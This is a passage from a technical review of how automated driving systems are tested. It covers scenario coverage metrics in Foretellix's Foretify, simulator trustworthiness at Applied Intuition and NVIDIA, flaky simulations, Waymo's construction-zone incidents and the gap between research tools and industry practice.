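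Applied to driving, the method counts situations on the road rather than the parts of a program that have run, as code coverage does. Other groups have used similar methods. In *Test Scenario Generation for Driving Simulators Using Constrained Randomization Technique*, Khastgir, Dhadyalla and colleagues (2017) connected a driving simulator at the University of Warwick to Vitaq, a commercial test generator. They ran 150 scenarios with 20 random variants each, for a total of 3,000 runs.

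### Abstract and concrete scenarios

ASAM's OpenSCENARIO standard, which lets different simulators read the same scenario, comes in two formats. ASAM intends the XML format mainly for "predictable, highly precise scenarios". An XML file could specify a *cut-in* in which the car under test drives at 85 km/h on a particular motorway and another car moves into its lane 20 meters ahead.

The other form, OpenSCENARIO DSL, is a language that can also describe abstract scenarios. An abstract cut-in specifies only that another car starts in a neighboring lane and moves in front of the car under test. The road, the speeds and the gap can vary unless the engineer restricts them. According to Foretellix's *Making Sense of the Standards in AV*, one such description can expand into thousands of concrete variants on different maps. Foretellix had earlier published its own language, M-SDL, which SAE International's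 *Delivering Self-driving Definitions* (2020) describes.

Foretify produces the variants by solving constraints. Starting from a random seed, it picks values that satisfy all the engineer's conditions and fit the map. A cut-in, for example, needs a road with two lanes in the same direction. Foretellix documents an optional check that reports contradictory conditions. It advertises *Foretify Generate* as having a library of more than 200 abstract scenarios and being compatible with leading simulators.

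Scenario values can shift during a run because the car under test reacts. If the plan calls for a 15-meter gap but the car slows down early, the other car may cut in 25 meters ahead. Foretellix says the other road users adapt during the run to preserve the intended situation. The coverage count should still use the gap that occurred, and the settings in Foretellix's *Input Coverage Optimizer* let users record the requested and actual values separately.

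The ranges worth testing come from the system's *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work. An ODD might include motorways at up to 130 km/h in dry weather or rain, but exclude snow. ISO 34503 provides a common way to classify these conditions, and ASAM's OpenODD provides a machine-readable format for them. The ODD determines what counts as full coverage, since a car that drives itself only on motorways doesn't need tests of cut-ins in town.

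### From one cut-in to 216 combinations

Suppose an engineer wants to vary three things in the cut-in:

- the speed of the car under test, from 10 to 130 km/h in steps of 10 (12 ranges)
- the gap when the other car starts to move over, from 0 to 60 meters in steps of 10 (6 ranges)
- the road type, which is motorway, rural or urban (3 values)

Using the syntax in ASAM's *Coverage*, the engineer could add these lines to the scenario:

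```
cover(ego_speed, unit: kph, range: [10..130], every: 10, event: cut_in_start)
cover(gap, unit: m, range: [0..60], every: 10, event: cut_in_start)
cover(road_type, event: cut_in_start)
cover(speed_gap_road, items: [ego_speed, gap, road_type],
      event: cut_in_start, target: 2)
```

The first three lines record each value at the moment the cut-in starts. The last line combines them and sets a target of at least two runs for each of the 12 × 6 × 3 = 216 combinations.

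Part of the resulting report could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Speed | Gap | Road | Hits | Failed runs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–90 km/h | 20–30 m | motorway | 4 | 0 | Reached target |
| 80–90 km/h | 10–20 m | motorway | 2 | 1 | Reached target |
| 80–90 km/h | 0–10 m | motorway | 1 | 1 | Below target |
| 80–90 km/h | 0–10 m | rural | 0 | – | No hits |

The rural combination in the last row is a *coverage hole*. The engineer can write a test for it or remove it from the plan. The 10–20 meter combination counts as complete, although one of its two runs failed.

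Foretify also calculates an overall grade, and Foretellix's *Analyzing metrics* describes three ways to do it. Suppose 200 random runs hit every speed range, gap range and road type at least once. Of the 216 combinations, 51 get two or more hits, 79 get one and 86 get none. The three grades are then:

- *Average*: 81%. This is the mean of the grades for speed, gap and road type (100% each) and for the combinations (24%).
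- *Binary aggregation*: 30%. Of the 237 ranges, road types and combinations, 72 have reached their target.
- *Progressive aggregation*: 45%. The runs supplied 202 of the 453 hits that the plan requires.

The average is the default setting. Here it inflates the grade because each of the three easy items counts as much as all 216 combinations together. ASAM's standard does not specify the calculation, so two tools could give different grades for the same runs.

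None of the three formulas accounts for whether the car drove safely. If the grade includes all runs, a car that crashed in every combination would still reach 100%. Measurements such as the time to collision appear in the report but don't affect the grade.

### How fast the count grows

Each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations. The last column shows how long it would take to run every combination once at about 47 seconds per run, the speed of the simulator in the truck experiment by Warner and colleagues.

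| Parameters | Combinations | Time for one run each |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, gap and road type | 216 | 2.8 hours |
| + side of the cut-in (2) | 432 | 5.6 hours |
| + light: day, dusk or night (3) | 1,296 | 17 hours |
| + weather: dry, rain, fog or snow (4) | 5,184 | 2.8 days |
| + speed difference between the cars (5) | 25,920 | 14 days |
| + type of the other vehicle (4) | 103,680 | 56 days |

ASAM gives 50 observations of each combination as an example goal for road driving. Meeting that goal in simulation would take 7.7 years with all eight parameters. A thousand simulators in parallel could finish in about three days, but adding three more parameters with ten ranges each would raise the total simulation time to about 7,700 years.

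Engineers therefore have to choose which parameters to combine. One option is to cover only pairs, such as every speed with every gap and every type of weather with every road. The eight parameters have just 631 such pairs, and each run covers 28 of them. But a failure may occur only when three conditions combine, such as dusk, a truck and a small gap, and the plan may never produce that combination.

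### Filling the holes

Random generation repeats tested combinations more often as the holes fill up. If all 216 combinations were equally likely, it would take about 1,300 runs on average to test each one at least once. Foretify's Input Coverage Optimizer reduces the repetition by adding constraints that push the generator toward untested values.

Foretellix recommends first using this optimizer to remove values that can't occur. The optimizer aims a set number of runs, one by default, at each individual range, such as a speed of 280 to 300 km/h, and proposes dropping any range it never hits. If runs aimed at a difficult range hit it only one time in five, the optimizer would wrongly propose dropping it 80% of the time with one run and 11% of the time with ten. Foretellix advises users to check every proposed removal, since a misspelled vehicle type can also make a range look unreachable.

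An engineer can't directly set some quantities, such as time to collision, because they result from the run. For these, Foretellix's *Auto Steer Optimizer* describes a tool that repeats earlier tests, favoring those most likely to hit result ranges that are still short of their target number of hits. Unlike falsification, the tool targets any range with too few hits, whether or not it is dangerous. An engineer can make the search more like falsification by including "time to collision below 1 second" as one of the ranges. But the tool's basic strategy gives a test credit only for hitting an uncovered range, not for coming close, while a robustness score gives credit for each step toward a failure.

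Foretify can also pick the smallest set of runs that gives the same coverage grade, which saves computing time when a team repeats its tests. A run that adds no coverage may still be the only one that failed, so the team should keep the failing runs too. Both optimizers are commercial add-ons, and each run they start uses an optimizer license and a runtime license.

### Recorded drives, requirements and safety cases

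One half of Foretify, Foretify Generate, creates scenarios. The other half, described in Foretellix's *Foretify Evaluate*, analyzes both simulations and recorded drives. It searches recordings for abstract scenarios, so it could find every cut-in that a test fleet has encountered and sort them by speed, gap and road type. A team might learn that its road tests include thousands of cut-ins with large gaps but almost none with gaps below 10 meters, and simulate the missing ones. Foretify can also create variations of a recorded drive.

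How well this works depends on how accurately the software recognizes scenarios. If it misses a third of the cut-ins or misjudges their gaps, the coverage figures will be wrong. Foretellix's pages describe the feature but give no error rate, so a buyer should check the software's results against a sample of recordings labeled by hand. The recordings can also have faults. In December 2025, Foretellix announced a partnership with the data company Voxel51, whose software checks for misaligned sensors and poor labels before Foretify turns a drive into a simulation.

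Foretify organizes its coverage goals in a verification plan with sections and subsections. Users can define their own attributes for a section, so a team could track requirements by labeling each section with the number of the requirement it tests. Since Foretellix's *26.06.0 Release*, a run can also include external identifiers and links to the tools and data it came from. An engineer could then trace a requirement to its plan section, the runs that tested it and the original recording.

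Foretellix's *Scaling ADS Safety with AI-Powered Data-Driven Evaluation* presents combined coverage from simulation, test tracks and public roads as a measure of how complete testing is. This total can support a safety case, but it needs to be broken down by source because errors in the simulator affect simulated runs. Foretify makes this possible by storing the simulator, the map and the version of the system under test for every run.

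### Customers and current state

Foretellix's *Joint solution enables end-to-end data curation, audit, reconstruction, and scenario variation* (2025), a page of company announcements, names Torc, Volvo, Mazda, Woven by Toyota and Nuro as customers. Volvo and a Toyota investment fund also own shares in Foretellix. Torc, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck, says its developers use Foretellix's package of highway scenarios. In a statement published by MathWorks, a Mazda manager says Foretify and Simulink together allow efficient and exhaustive verification. These statements show that the companies use the product, but not how many faults it finds.

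Foretellix's largest claims, announced in May 2025, are that Foretify can halve development time and make it ten times as efficient to reach an optimal level of safety. The company described no comparison to support them in its announcement. It also claims that Foretify exposes bugs that would otherwise take millions of driven miles to find.

Foretellix is still developing the product. Besides the June 2026 release, Foretellix (2026) announced a package for developers who use NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models. In January 2026, CTech's *Foretellix lays off about 18% of its workforce* reported that the company, which had raised $135 million, was cutting 29 jobs. Foretellix attributed the cuts partly to its growing use of AI tools.

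### What full coverage leaves open

The main objection to coverage is that a team can test every planned combination and still not know how often the car will fail. For the cut-in, the failure probability is:

P(failure) = Σ (share of real cut-ins in combination i) × (share of those that end in failure)

The sum runs over all 216 combinations, but a coverage report doesn't contain the first factor, each combination's share of real cut-ins. Suppose the car fails half the time in three combinations and never in the others. If those three together make up a tenth of real cut-ins, the failure probability is 5%. If they make up one in 100,000, the failure probability is one in 200,000. The coverage report could be identical in both cases. Recorded drives can be used to estimate the shares of common combinations, but much less reliably those of rare ones.

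A combination that the report marks as complete can also contain an undetected failure. Suppose the car collides only at 87 to 88 km/h with a gap of 12 to 13 meters on a motorway. Those values fill 1% of one combination, so the two required runs have about a 2% chance of finding the collision. Fifty runs in that combination would raise the chance to 39%, and reaching 95% would take 299 runs. A falsification tool could need fewer runs by searching for inputs that reduce the smallest distance between the cars, if that distance shrinks gradually as the inputs approach the failure.

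Coverage also measures only the parameters in the plan. In the openpilot test by Norden and colleagues, low sun blinded the camera and the car accelerated into another car. A plan that lists only speed, gap and road type could reach 100% without any runs in low sun. Foretify's generator can vary conditions that the plan doesn't list, so it might produce low sun by chance, but that wouldn't change the coverage grade.

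The ARCH-COMP results give indirect evidence on how coverage compares with search, because random generation within constraints resembles the competition's random sampling. Two search tools broke the 120 speed limit in every run and random sampling never did, but random sampling beat several search tools on other requirements. These results don't transfer directly to Foretify, because its optimizers spread tests more evenly than random sampling does. A test with planted faults would be a fairer comparison. The two methods also work well together, since a team can use coverage runs to find combinations with small safety margins and then search within those.

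Defenders of coverage reply that it makes testing auditable. When a falsification tool finds nothing, an assessor learns little, because the search may have tested only a small part of the scenario space. A coverage plan shows which situations the team considered and how often it tested each one. An assessor concerned about low sun, for example, can see if the plan leaves it out. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a draft UN regulation under which manufacturers would provide the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Foretellix has a commercial interest in this requirement and says it helped shape the requirement. The quoted passages set no minimum coverage percentage.

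A team can raise the grade without running another test, so auditors need to check how it was calculated. Foretify lets users lower the required number of hits, exclude parts of the plan or switch to another formula. In the cut-in example, excluding urban driving above 60 km/h would remove 42 of the 216 combinations. The team should have to justify that exclusion, because a car that misreads a speed limit sign could drive at those speeds in a city.

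## Applied Intuition and NVIDIA: simulation platforms and how far to trust them

Coverage reports, counterexamples and failure probabilities are only as reliable as the simulator used to produce them. Many developers buy their simulator as part of a larger platform, and Applied Intuition and NVIDIA are two of the main suppliers.

### What the platforms sell

Applied Intuition sells several simulators. Object Sim, which Warner and colleagues used for the truck, works with objects and their positions, not camera images. Log Sim replays recorded drives, so engineers can see what newer software would have done when a safety driver had to intervene. Neural Sim turns a recording into a 3D scene and generates synthetic camera, radar and lidar (laser scanner) data from it. Customers can run these tests on their own computers or in large batches in the cloud.

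Halos, NVIDIA's safety system for autonomous vehicles, covers much more than testing. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as built on three computing platforms: DGX for training, Omniverse with Cosmos for simulation, and AGX inside the vehicle. NVIDIA's simulation software includes NuRec, which reconstructs scenes from recordings, and AlpaSim, which connects driving software to a simulated world.

Several established simulators compete with these platforms or work alongside them:

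- dSPACE sells simulation software together with test rigs for a car's real control computers.
- IPG CarMaker is best known for detailed models of how a vehicle moves.
- Siemens Prescan simulates sensors and traffic, and needs a local installation of Simulink.
- CARLA is free and open source, and researchers use it widely.

Neither Applied Intuition nor NVIDIA presents its platform as a tool for any of the three analyses. Applied Intuition advertises its Validation Toolset for linking requirements to test cases and assessing performance and coverage. It says development teams need "statistical confidence", but that does not amount to a documented method for estimating failure probability. NVIDIA advertises millions of scenario variations, and running that many may well turn up a counterexample even without a guided search.

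A buyer who wants to find the most likely failure or estimate the probability of failure should ask which component does the calculation and what disturbance model it uses. The buyer can instead attach an outside search program, as Warner and colleagues did.

### Replaying a log and closing the loop

Suppose a test car records a drive at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), with another car 30 meters behind at the same speed. Engineers replay the recording with new software, which brakes at 4 m/s² for an object that the old software ignored. The car behind keeps its recorded speed, because its driver had no reason to brake in the original drive, and it hits the test car 3.9 seconds after the braking starts. Engineers can't use this collision to judge the new software, because a real driver would have reacted to the braking.

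In a closed-loop simulation, a driver model controls the car behind. If the model reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, the car stops with 10 meters to spare, but if it reacts after two seconds, the cars collide. Closing the loop removes the false collision, but the result depends on how well the model represents real drivers.

Log replay works well when the new software drives almost exactly as the old software did. For example, it can show whether a new version detects pedestrians that the previous one missed.

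Vendors don't all mean the same thing by "closed-loop". Applied Intuition (2021) announced Log Sim as "closed-loop log replay", which leaves open whether other drivers react. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a report on a system that generates camera images for AlpaSim, calls the loop closed because the simulated car's actions change what its cameras show next. But the paths of the other vehicles are fixed in advance, for example from a recording, so the car behind could still drive into the simulated car when it brakes. Applied Intuition (2025) uses a stricter definition for Neural Sim's closed-loop measurements, in which the other road users also adapt. Buyers should ask separately whether the sensor data and the other road users respond to the car's actions.

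### One warning system in two simulators

A simulator can mislead engineers in two ways. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call it a *false alarm* when a simulated failure doesn't happen in reality, and *false confidence* when the simulator misses a real one.

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested how closely two commercial simulators agree by running the same pedestrian-detection system, PeVi, in Prescan and in ESI's Pro-SiVIC. PeVi warns the driver but doesn't brake. The team kept the scene simple, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right.

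A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. A test counted as a safety violation if PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian and the car came either within 1 meter of her or within half a second of hitting her. The team ran 40 searches of 150 minutes in each simulator, which produced 400 tests from each, and then ran every test in the other simulator.

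| Simulator used for the search | Violations found | Still violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Prescan | 229 of 400 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 of 400 | 212 (90%) |

Two-thirds of the Prescan violations, 151 tests, disappeared in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of them, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, and in the other 45 PeVi detected the pedestrian. Another 38 tests that PeVi passed in Prescan became violations in Pro-SiVIC. Because the totals are almost the same, a team comparing only the number of failures would have missed these differences and concluded that the simulators agree.

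The apparent causes also differed between the simulators. In Prescan, most violations occurred when the car drove faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC the pedestrian's direction and speed explained most of them. The only conclusion that held in both was that PeVi failed in every generated test at 72 km/h or more, so an engineer with both sets of results would sensibly start with that finding.

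Borg and colleagues had no real car to compare the simulators with, so they couldn't tell which one was more realistic. About a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC to PeVi were also lost, so the team repeated each Pro-SiVIC run 20 times. The software versions date from 2018 and 2019. But the scene was about as simple as a driving test can be, and the simulators would probably disagree at least as much in city traffic.

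Search algorithms may make the problem worse because they look for scenarios that lower the score, whether the cause is a weakness in the car or a quirk in the simulator.

One remedy is to use two simulators and prioritize the failures they agree on. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) did this for a lane-keeping system, and the two simulators together predicted failures on a digital twin better than either did alone. But a digital twin is itself a virtual model, and two simulators can share the same error.

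### Identical runs with different results

A simulator may give different results when the same test is repeated. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving model, TransFuser++. They called a scenario *flaky* if the number of violations of any safety rule changed between runs. They found 96 flaky scenarios (43.6%), 46 of which had three or more different outcomes.

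In one scenario, another car cut in on a three-lane motorway. In some runs it pulled ahead before changing lanes and caused a severe collision. In others it changed lanes while still slightly behind, and the car under test recovered from a milder impact. Across all the scenarios, the two rules with the most variation were keeping up with traffic and avoiding collisions with other vehicles.

Almost all the runs began to diverge within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause lies in how CARLA sets up a scenario. The version tested, 0.9.15, also has a known fault in its collision check. The simpler simulator MetaDrive was far more consistent, with 3 flaky scenarios in 1,000, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the MetaDrive tests used a different driving model and roads without pedestrians.

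*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) found a milder form of the problem in CARLA. Five runs with the same settings and random seed produced two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical up to a collision, then diverged. A search for collisions would have found this one in every run, but a team comparing two software versions by their scores could mistake this variation for an improvement.

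At least one other simulator has the same weakness as CARLA. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), 30 identically configured runs of a motion-control simulation gave different results even without added sensor noise. One cause was that the simulator's programs ran independently of one another, so small variations in computing time affected the result.

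Flakiness matters for everyday testing. Suppose a scenario ends in a collision in three of every ten runs. An engineer changes the software and repeats the test once. Even if the change did nothing, the test has a 70% chance of passing. The chance of passing ten repeats in a row is about 3%, but running them takes ten times as much computation. Flakiness is also a problem for adaptive stress testing with tree search, which relies on exact replays.

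### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

Log replay has another limit for software that uses cameras. If the simulated car moves half a meter to the left of the recorded path, the recorded images show the road from the wrong place. Applied Intuition's *Introducing Neural Sim* gives this as the reason plain replay can't support closed-loop tests with sensor data. The older solution, building a virtual world, takes a lot of manual work.

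Neural reconstruction builds the simulated world from the recording. A common method, *Gaussian splatting*, represents a street as a cloud of small, semi-transparent colored blobs. The software adjusts their positions, shapes and colors until pictures rendered from the cloud match the recorded ones. It can then render the street from positions where no camera has been.

NuRec takes about 75 minutes to reconstruct one scene. *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a faster version that produces the scene in a single pass through a trained network. Its developers ran five configurations of driving software in both kinds of reconstruction, with six 20-second trials per scene. The experiment tests whether the fast version can replace the slow one, but not whether the software would drive the same way on the real street.

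Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on a small scale in *Cam2Sim*. They recorded a 450-meter residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars on the roadway. A neural network steered a Volkswagen Passat along it at a constant 20 km/h, using only a front camera. The team then ran the same network in CARLA, once with CARLA's own images and once with images from Gaussian splatting.

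| | Real street | CARLA images | Reconstructed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Distance completed | 100% | 20–23% | 100% |
| Positions outside the driving corridor | 0% | – | 67.3% |

With CARLA's images, the car left the road twice and hit another car once. All three were false alarms, since the real car had no trouble. None of them occurred with the reconstructed images, which is good evidence that appearance alone can determine the outcome for a network of this kind.

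The match was still loose. With reconstructed images, the car spent two-thirds of the drive outside the corridor, by about half a meter on average, although the real car never left it. Half a meter matters on a street with parked cars. Three runs are also very few, since a car that finished only half the time would complete three in a row one time in eight. The experiment can reveal false alarms, but because the real car never failed, it can't show whether a reconstruction would miss a real failure, which is the more dangerous error. The scene also had no moving traffic.

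*NVIDIA OmniDreams* explains that scenes reconstructed from camera recordings are hard to extend beyond the recorded route or to fill with new content. *Apollo World* (2026) extends them by combining several drives through the same streets, which lets the simulated car drive continuously within the mapped area. It also adds traffic that reacts to the car.

A *world model* generates the images itself. OmniDreams was trained on about 21,000 hours of driving video. It generates a few frames at a time from a text description of the weather and light, a schematic view of the road with other road users as boxes, and a memory of its earlier frames. It can produce up to 68 frames per second for one camera on a single GB300 processor. The developers say that models of this kind can produce storms, or a mattress on the roof of a car, without a recording of that scene.

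That freedom makes the images hard to check. Engineers can compare a reconstruction with the original video, but they have no footage to compare with an invented storm. If the model draws a pedestrian slightly more clearly than she would appear in real rain, the simulated car will detect her too early and pass the test because of that error.

Research on the gap between simulation and reality has not settled how far to trust simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which 76% tried to reduce the gap. Only 61 of the 235 measured more than one possible difference, such as in sensor data, driving behavior, vehicle motion or safety outcomes. Better images alone don't show that the verdict from a simulated test would match the verdict from a real one. The earlier track experiment with Scenic compared verdicts directly, but with only seven tests.

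### Construction closures on the freeway

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has used large-scale simulation for years. It also tests on closed courses and introduces its cars to public roads in phases (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

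Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and a nationwide pause. Waymo made corrections and began restoring the rides in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A simulated test that checks only for collisions would have passed all of them. Catching the fault requires a specification that forbids entering a closed lane and scenarios that include closures. A replayed drive includes a closure only if the car recorded one or an engineer added it.

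Scoring can also hide this kind of fault. *Beyond Infraction Scores* reports that TransFuser++ stopped whenever the way ahead was blocked in one group of tests, yet had the lowest average driving score of the agents. The usual score doesn't distinguish correct stops from failures to stop.

The public accounts don't describe what Waymo had simulated. Its tests may have lacked such closures or modeled them badly, or they may have exposed the fault without leading to a sufficient fix. The case is therefore weak evidence about any particular simulator, but stronger evidence that a company with great resources can try to fix a known fault, return to service and have it recur.

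It also shows the limits of an overall safety record. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, but an average can be good while one kind of situation remains unsolved. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that the software has kept changing, so many of those miles were driven with earlier versions.

### When the vendor also builds the driving system

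Applied Intuition no longer sells only tools. It has developed its own self-driving system, which it tests with Neural Sim and announced it was deploying in Japan in June (Applied Intuition, 2026). The company says its engineers run thousands of neural simulations a day and find bugs months earlier than they would on the road. It also argues that constant internal use makes Neural Sim credible to outside customers.

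Daily use shows that a simulator is useful, and engineers who depend on it will notice faults that a sales demonstration would never expose. But its results could still be wrong. Applied Intuition says Neural Sim calculates about a dozen measures of realism and calls closed-loop comparison with real drives the "gold standard", but its account gives no values for any of them.

A company that sells a driving system and tests it in its own simulator gains if the simulator is lenient. A subtler problem arises if the same recordings train the driving software and supply the test scenes. The software will then be weak in any situation missing from the recordings, and the tests won't show it because they lack that situation too.

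NVIDIA is in a similar position, because it offers the driving model Alpamayo, the simulator and the computer in the car. Its researchers have also built a driving model from OmniDreams. In preliminary results on a dataset of reconstructed drives, this model collided in 4.2% of tests, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5. If the researchers had tested it inside OmniDreams, the driving model and the simulated world would have shared the same learned picture of how traffic looks, including its errors.

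Safety standards deal with independence mainly by regulating who checks the work. For the most dangerous functions in a car, ISO 26262 requires an assessor who is independent of the developing department in management, resources and authority to release the product, though the assessor can work for the same company. In aviation, DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to carry out many of the checks on the most critical software. Neither standard forbids a company from using a simulator it built.

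An independent assessor who sees only the vendor's own simulations can miss the same problems as the vendor. She could ask for a sample of the tests, including some that the system passed, to be repeated in another company's simulator and on a track. Repeating only the failures would never reveal tests that the system passed in the vendor's simulator but would fail elsewhere.

Applied Intuition now both supplies and competes with carmakers that develop their own driving software. This is a further concern for them because Neural Sim works from a customer's recorded drives, which show where the customer's cars struggle. A customer could keep those recordings in-house by running the software on its own computers, which Applied Intuition allows.

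## Why research algorithms are slow to become usable tools

University groups publish their search algorithms in detail, but few engineering teams outside universities use them. In *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz (2022) reviewed 195 papers selected from 10,735 search results. They examined which tools the papers used, whether those tools were available, and whether the techniques had worked in industry. They found very limited evidence of industrial use, and many papers lacked any rigorous measure of how well their technique worked.

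*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) similarly found that only about eight of the 33 developers surveyed (24%) had used tools to verify and validate their models. The tools listed include Simulink Design Verifier, two model checkers and custom software, but not S-TaLiRo or Breach. Eight people are too few to show that companies avoid these two toolboxes.

### What engineers ask for

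In *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lou, Deng and colleagues (2021) interviewed developers at ten autonomous driving companies, surveyed 100 people who had worked on driving systems, and compared the answers with 42 research papers. Of the survey respondents, 68% rated better tools for labeling recorded data as important or very important, compared with 63% for finding unexpected situations, 51% for building complex scenarios and 48% for faster testing. Researchers had paid most attention to unexpected situations, but respondents most wanted help with labeling, which search algorithms don't do.

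The survey is only a rough guide to industry, because about 5% of the 1,978 people Lou and colleagues sent it to gave usable answers, and 54% of those respondents worked at research institutes.

Research and industry were also working on different kinds of systems. Many published methods had shown promising results on *end-to-end* models, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into steering and braking. None of the ten interviewees worked on such a model. Their companies split the task into modules for perception, prediction, planning and control.

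By 2026, end-to-end systems had become a pressing concern for at least one large carmaker. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked four of its engineers for open questions about testing and five to rate them on a five-point scale. How to test end-to-end systems and how to argue that the testing is complete tied for first at 4.40. The credibility of simulation came third at 4.20, but with only five raters, one person scoring it a point higher would have closed the gap.

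The team then looked for research on the two top questions and kept 17 of nearly 1,400 papers. Sixteen propose ways to generate dangerous scenarios, and one deals with completeness. The imbalance is partly due to the selection, which admitted only papers explicitly about end-to-end driving and so left out general work on coverage and failure probability. But it matches what experts said in Song, Gao and colleagues' *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), which covers nine companies in six countries. The experts combine requirements, coverage, mileage and engineering experience to decide when to stop testing, and none knew a generally effective way to define "safe enough". The researchers found seven of the nine companies through their own contacts, so the companies may not be typical.

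At the carmaker, 21 engineers heard a summary of each of the 17 methods and considered most of them relevant, but they did not try the methods on their own software. Their doubts and the other studies point to five obstacles.

### Requirements in formal logic

Temporal logic is the most common language for requirements in the papers that Araujo and colleagues reviewed, but few engineers write it. Reactive Systems dropped a planned temporal-logic feature from Reactis for that reason.

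Simulink's *requirements tables* are easier to read. Each requirement has a precondition and a postcondition, and must hold throughout the run. Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables*, give an example for the automatic transmission:

| Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|
| Throttle from 0 to 100 and brake from 0 to 325 | Engine speed at most 4,650 rpm |

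Earlier research defined a score for these tables that works much like robustness, so a search tool can use a table in place of a formula.

The score has the same problem with mixed units as robustness in STL. In one run, the engine reaches about 4,765 rpm, which is 115 rpm over the limit, with the throttle at 96.31. The score is only −3.69 because a requirement counts as satisfied whenever its precondition is false, and this precondition would become false if the throttle rose by more than 3.69, to above 100. The throttle can't go above 100, so an optimizer would be following a number that doesn't measure how far the engine is over the limit.

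Tables can also contain wrong or outdated requirements. If a team changes the engine but leaves the old speed limit in place, the search will return "failures" that nobody wants to fix. Babikian and colleagues automate the correction. Their method takes recorded runs and a requirement that at least one of them violates, then searches for a changed requirement that all the runs satisfy. They describe two possible repairs for the run above:

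- Raise the limit to 4,800 rpm. The run then passes with 35 rpm to spare.
- Keep the limit, but suspend it once the throttle has stayed at 96.3 or higher for 2.56 seconds. The run passes because the limit no longer applies when the engine exceeds it.

A limit of 46,500 rpm would also make every run pass, but it would be useless. The method therefore favors repairs that stay close to the original, make sense for the system, and still apply during the recorded runs. The team tested seven versions of the method on 12 requirements from six case studies and reports that it produces correct and useful repairs.

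"Correct" here means only that the recorded runs satisfy the new requirement. If the engine speed were a real fault, the same procedure would change the requirement to permit it. Babikian and colleagues assume an engineer has already decided that the requirement is wrong and the system is right. In safety work, that decision is the hard part, and the method doesn't help engineers make it.

### Connecting the tool to a simulator

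In the survey by Lou and colleagues, 65% of respondents found it cumbersome to build scenarios with simulators' languages and libraries. A simple lane cut took 258 lines in OpenSCENARIO. The Scenic program for a pedestrian behind a parked car is 11 lines long, although it relies on a ready-made library for CARLA.

A shorter language doesn't help when the scenarios are fixed. Many of the carmaker's scenarios were recordings that its engineers could not fully search or modify. They liked AutoFuzz, which repeatedly alters scenarios and uses a neural network to pick the most promising ones, but said their infrastructure did not yet support such large-scale changes. SafeMVDrive uses a vision-language model to pick the most dangerous vehicle, a second model to plan a collision course and a third to render the camera video. The engineers expected fitting this chain of models into their existing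 tools to take a lot of work.

The easiest way around this obstacle is to keep the search program outside the simulator and require as little as possible of the simulator itself. Warner and colleagues did this with Object Sim, and Ψ-TaLiRo and adaptive stress testing need only a few functions from the user. But someone still has to write those functions for each simulator and update them when the simulator changes. Few people can easily do this, because research groups rarely have access to a company's simulator and the company's engineers rarely know the research code.

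A validation tool can connect properly to a system's software and still test the wrong version. One expert told Song, Gao and colleagues that a neural network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's computer. A search on the development version can therefore find failures that don't occur in the car and miss some that do.

### Settings for each problem

Many tools work well only after someone has tuned them to the problem. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition, for instance, ATheNA's team weighted each hand-written score according to how much they trusted it. Running one search of 1,500 runs for each of ARIsTEO's 35 trial configurations would take four weeks on the truck simulator.

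The user also has to choose which parameters the search may vary. The carmaker's engineers pointed out that even simple traffic situations have many parameters, and that papers often leave unclear which ones the researchers included. EpiTESTER, one of the 17 methods, makes part of this choice automatically. It is a genetic algorithm with a neural network that estimates which parameters matter most. The algorithm varies those and temporarily fixes the others. If each parameter has five possible values, fixing 12 parameters reduces the number of combinations by a factor of about 244 million. The engineers found this highly useful for their growing scenario database. However, the search may miss a rare combination in which a seemingly unimportant parameter, such as the height of the sun, does matter.

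Language models may also reduce tuning, but so far the evidence for this comes mostly from public benchmarks.

### Prototypes without maintainers

The model checkers Prism and Uppaal, the robot simulator Gazebo, and MATLAB with Simulink appear most often in the papers that Araujo and colleagues reviewed. All of these tools have had organized support for many years, which new prototypes seldom get. RRT-Rex and falsify had no public release in 2021, and work on the AST Toolbox has apparently stopped.

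Research algorithms are probably slow to become usable tools because universities reward publishing new algorithms far more than maintaining existing code, such as repairing an installation script after a library update. The student who wrote the code usually leaves within a few years, so a company that builds its testing around such a tool may have to take over the maintenance.

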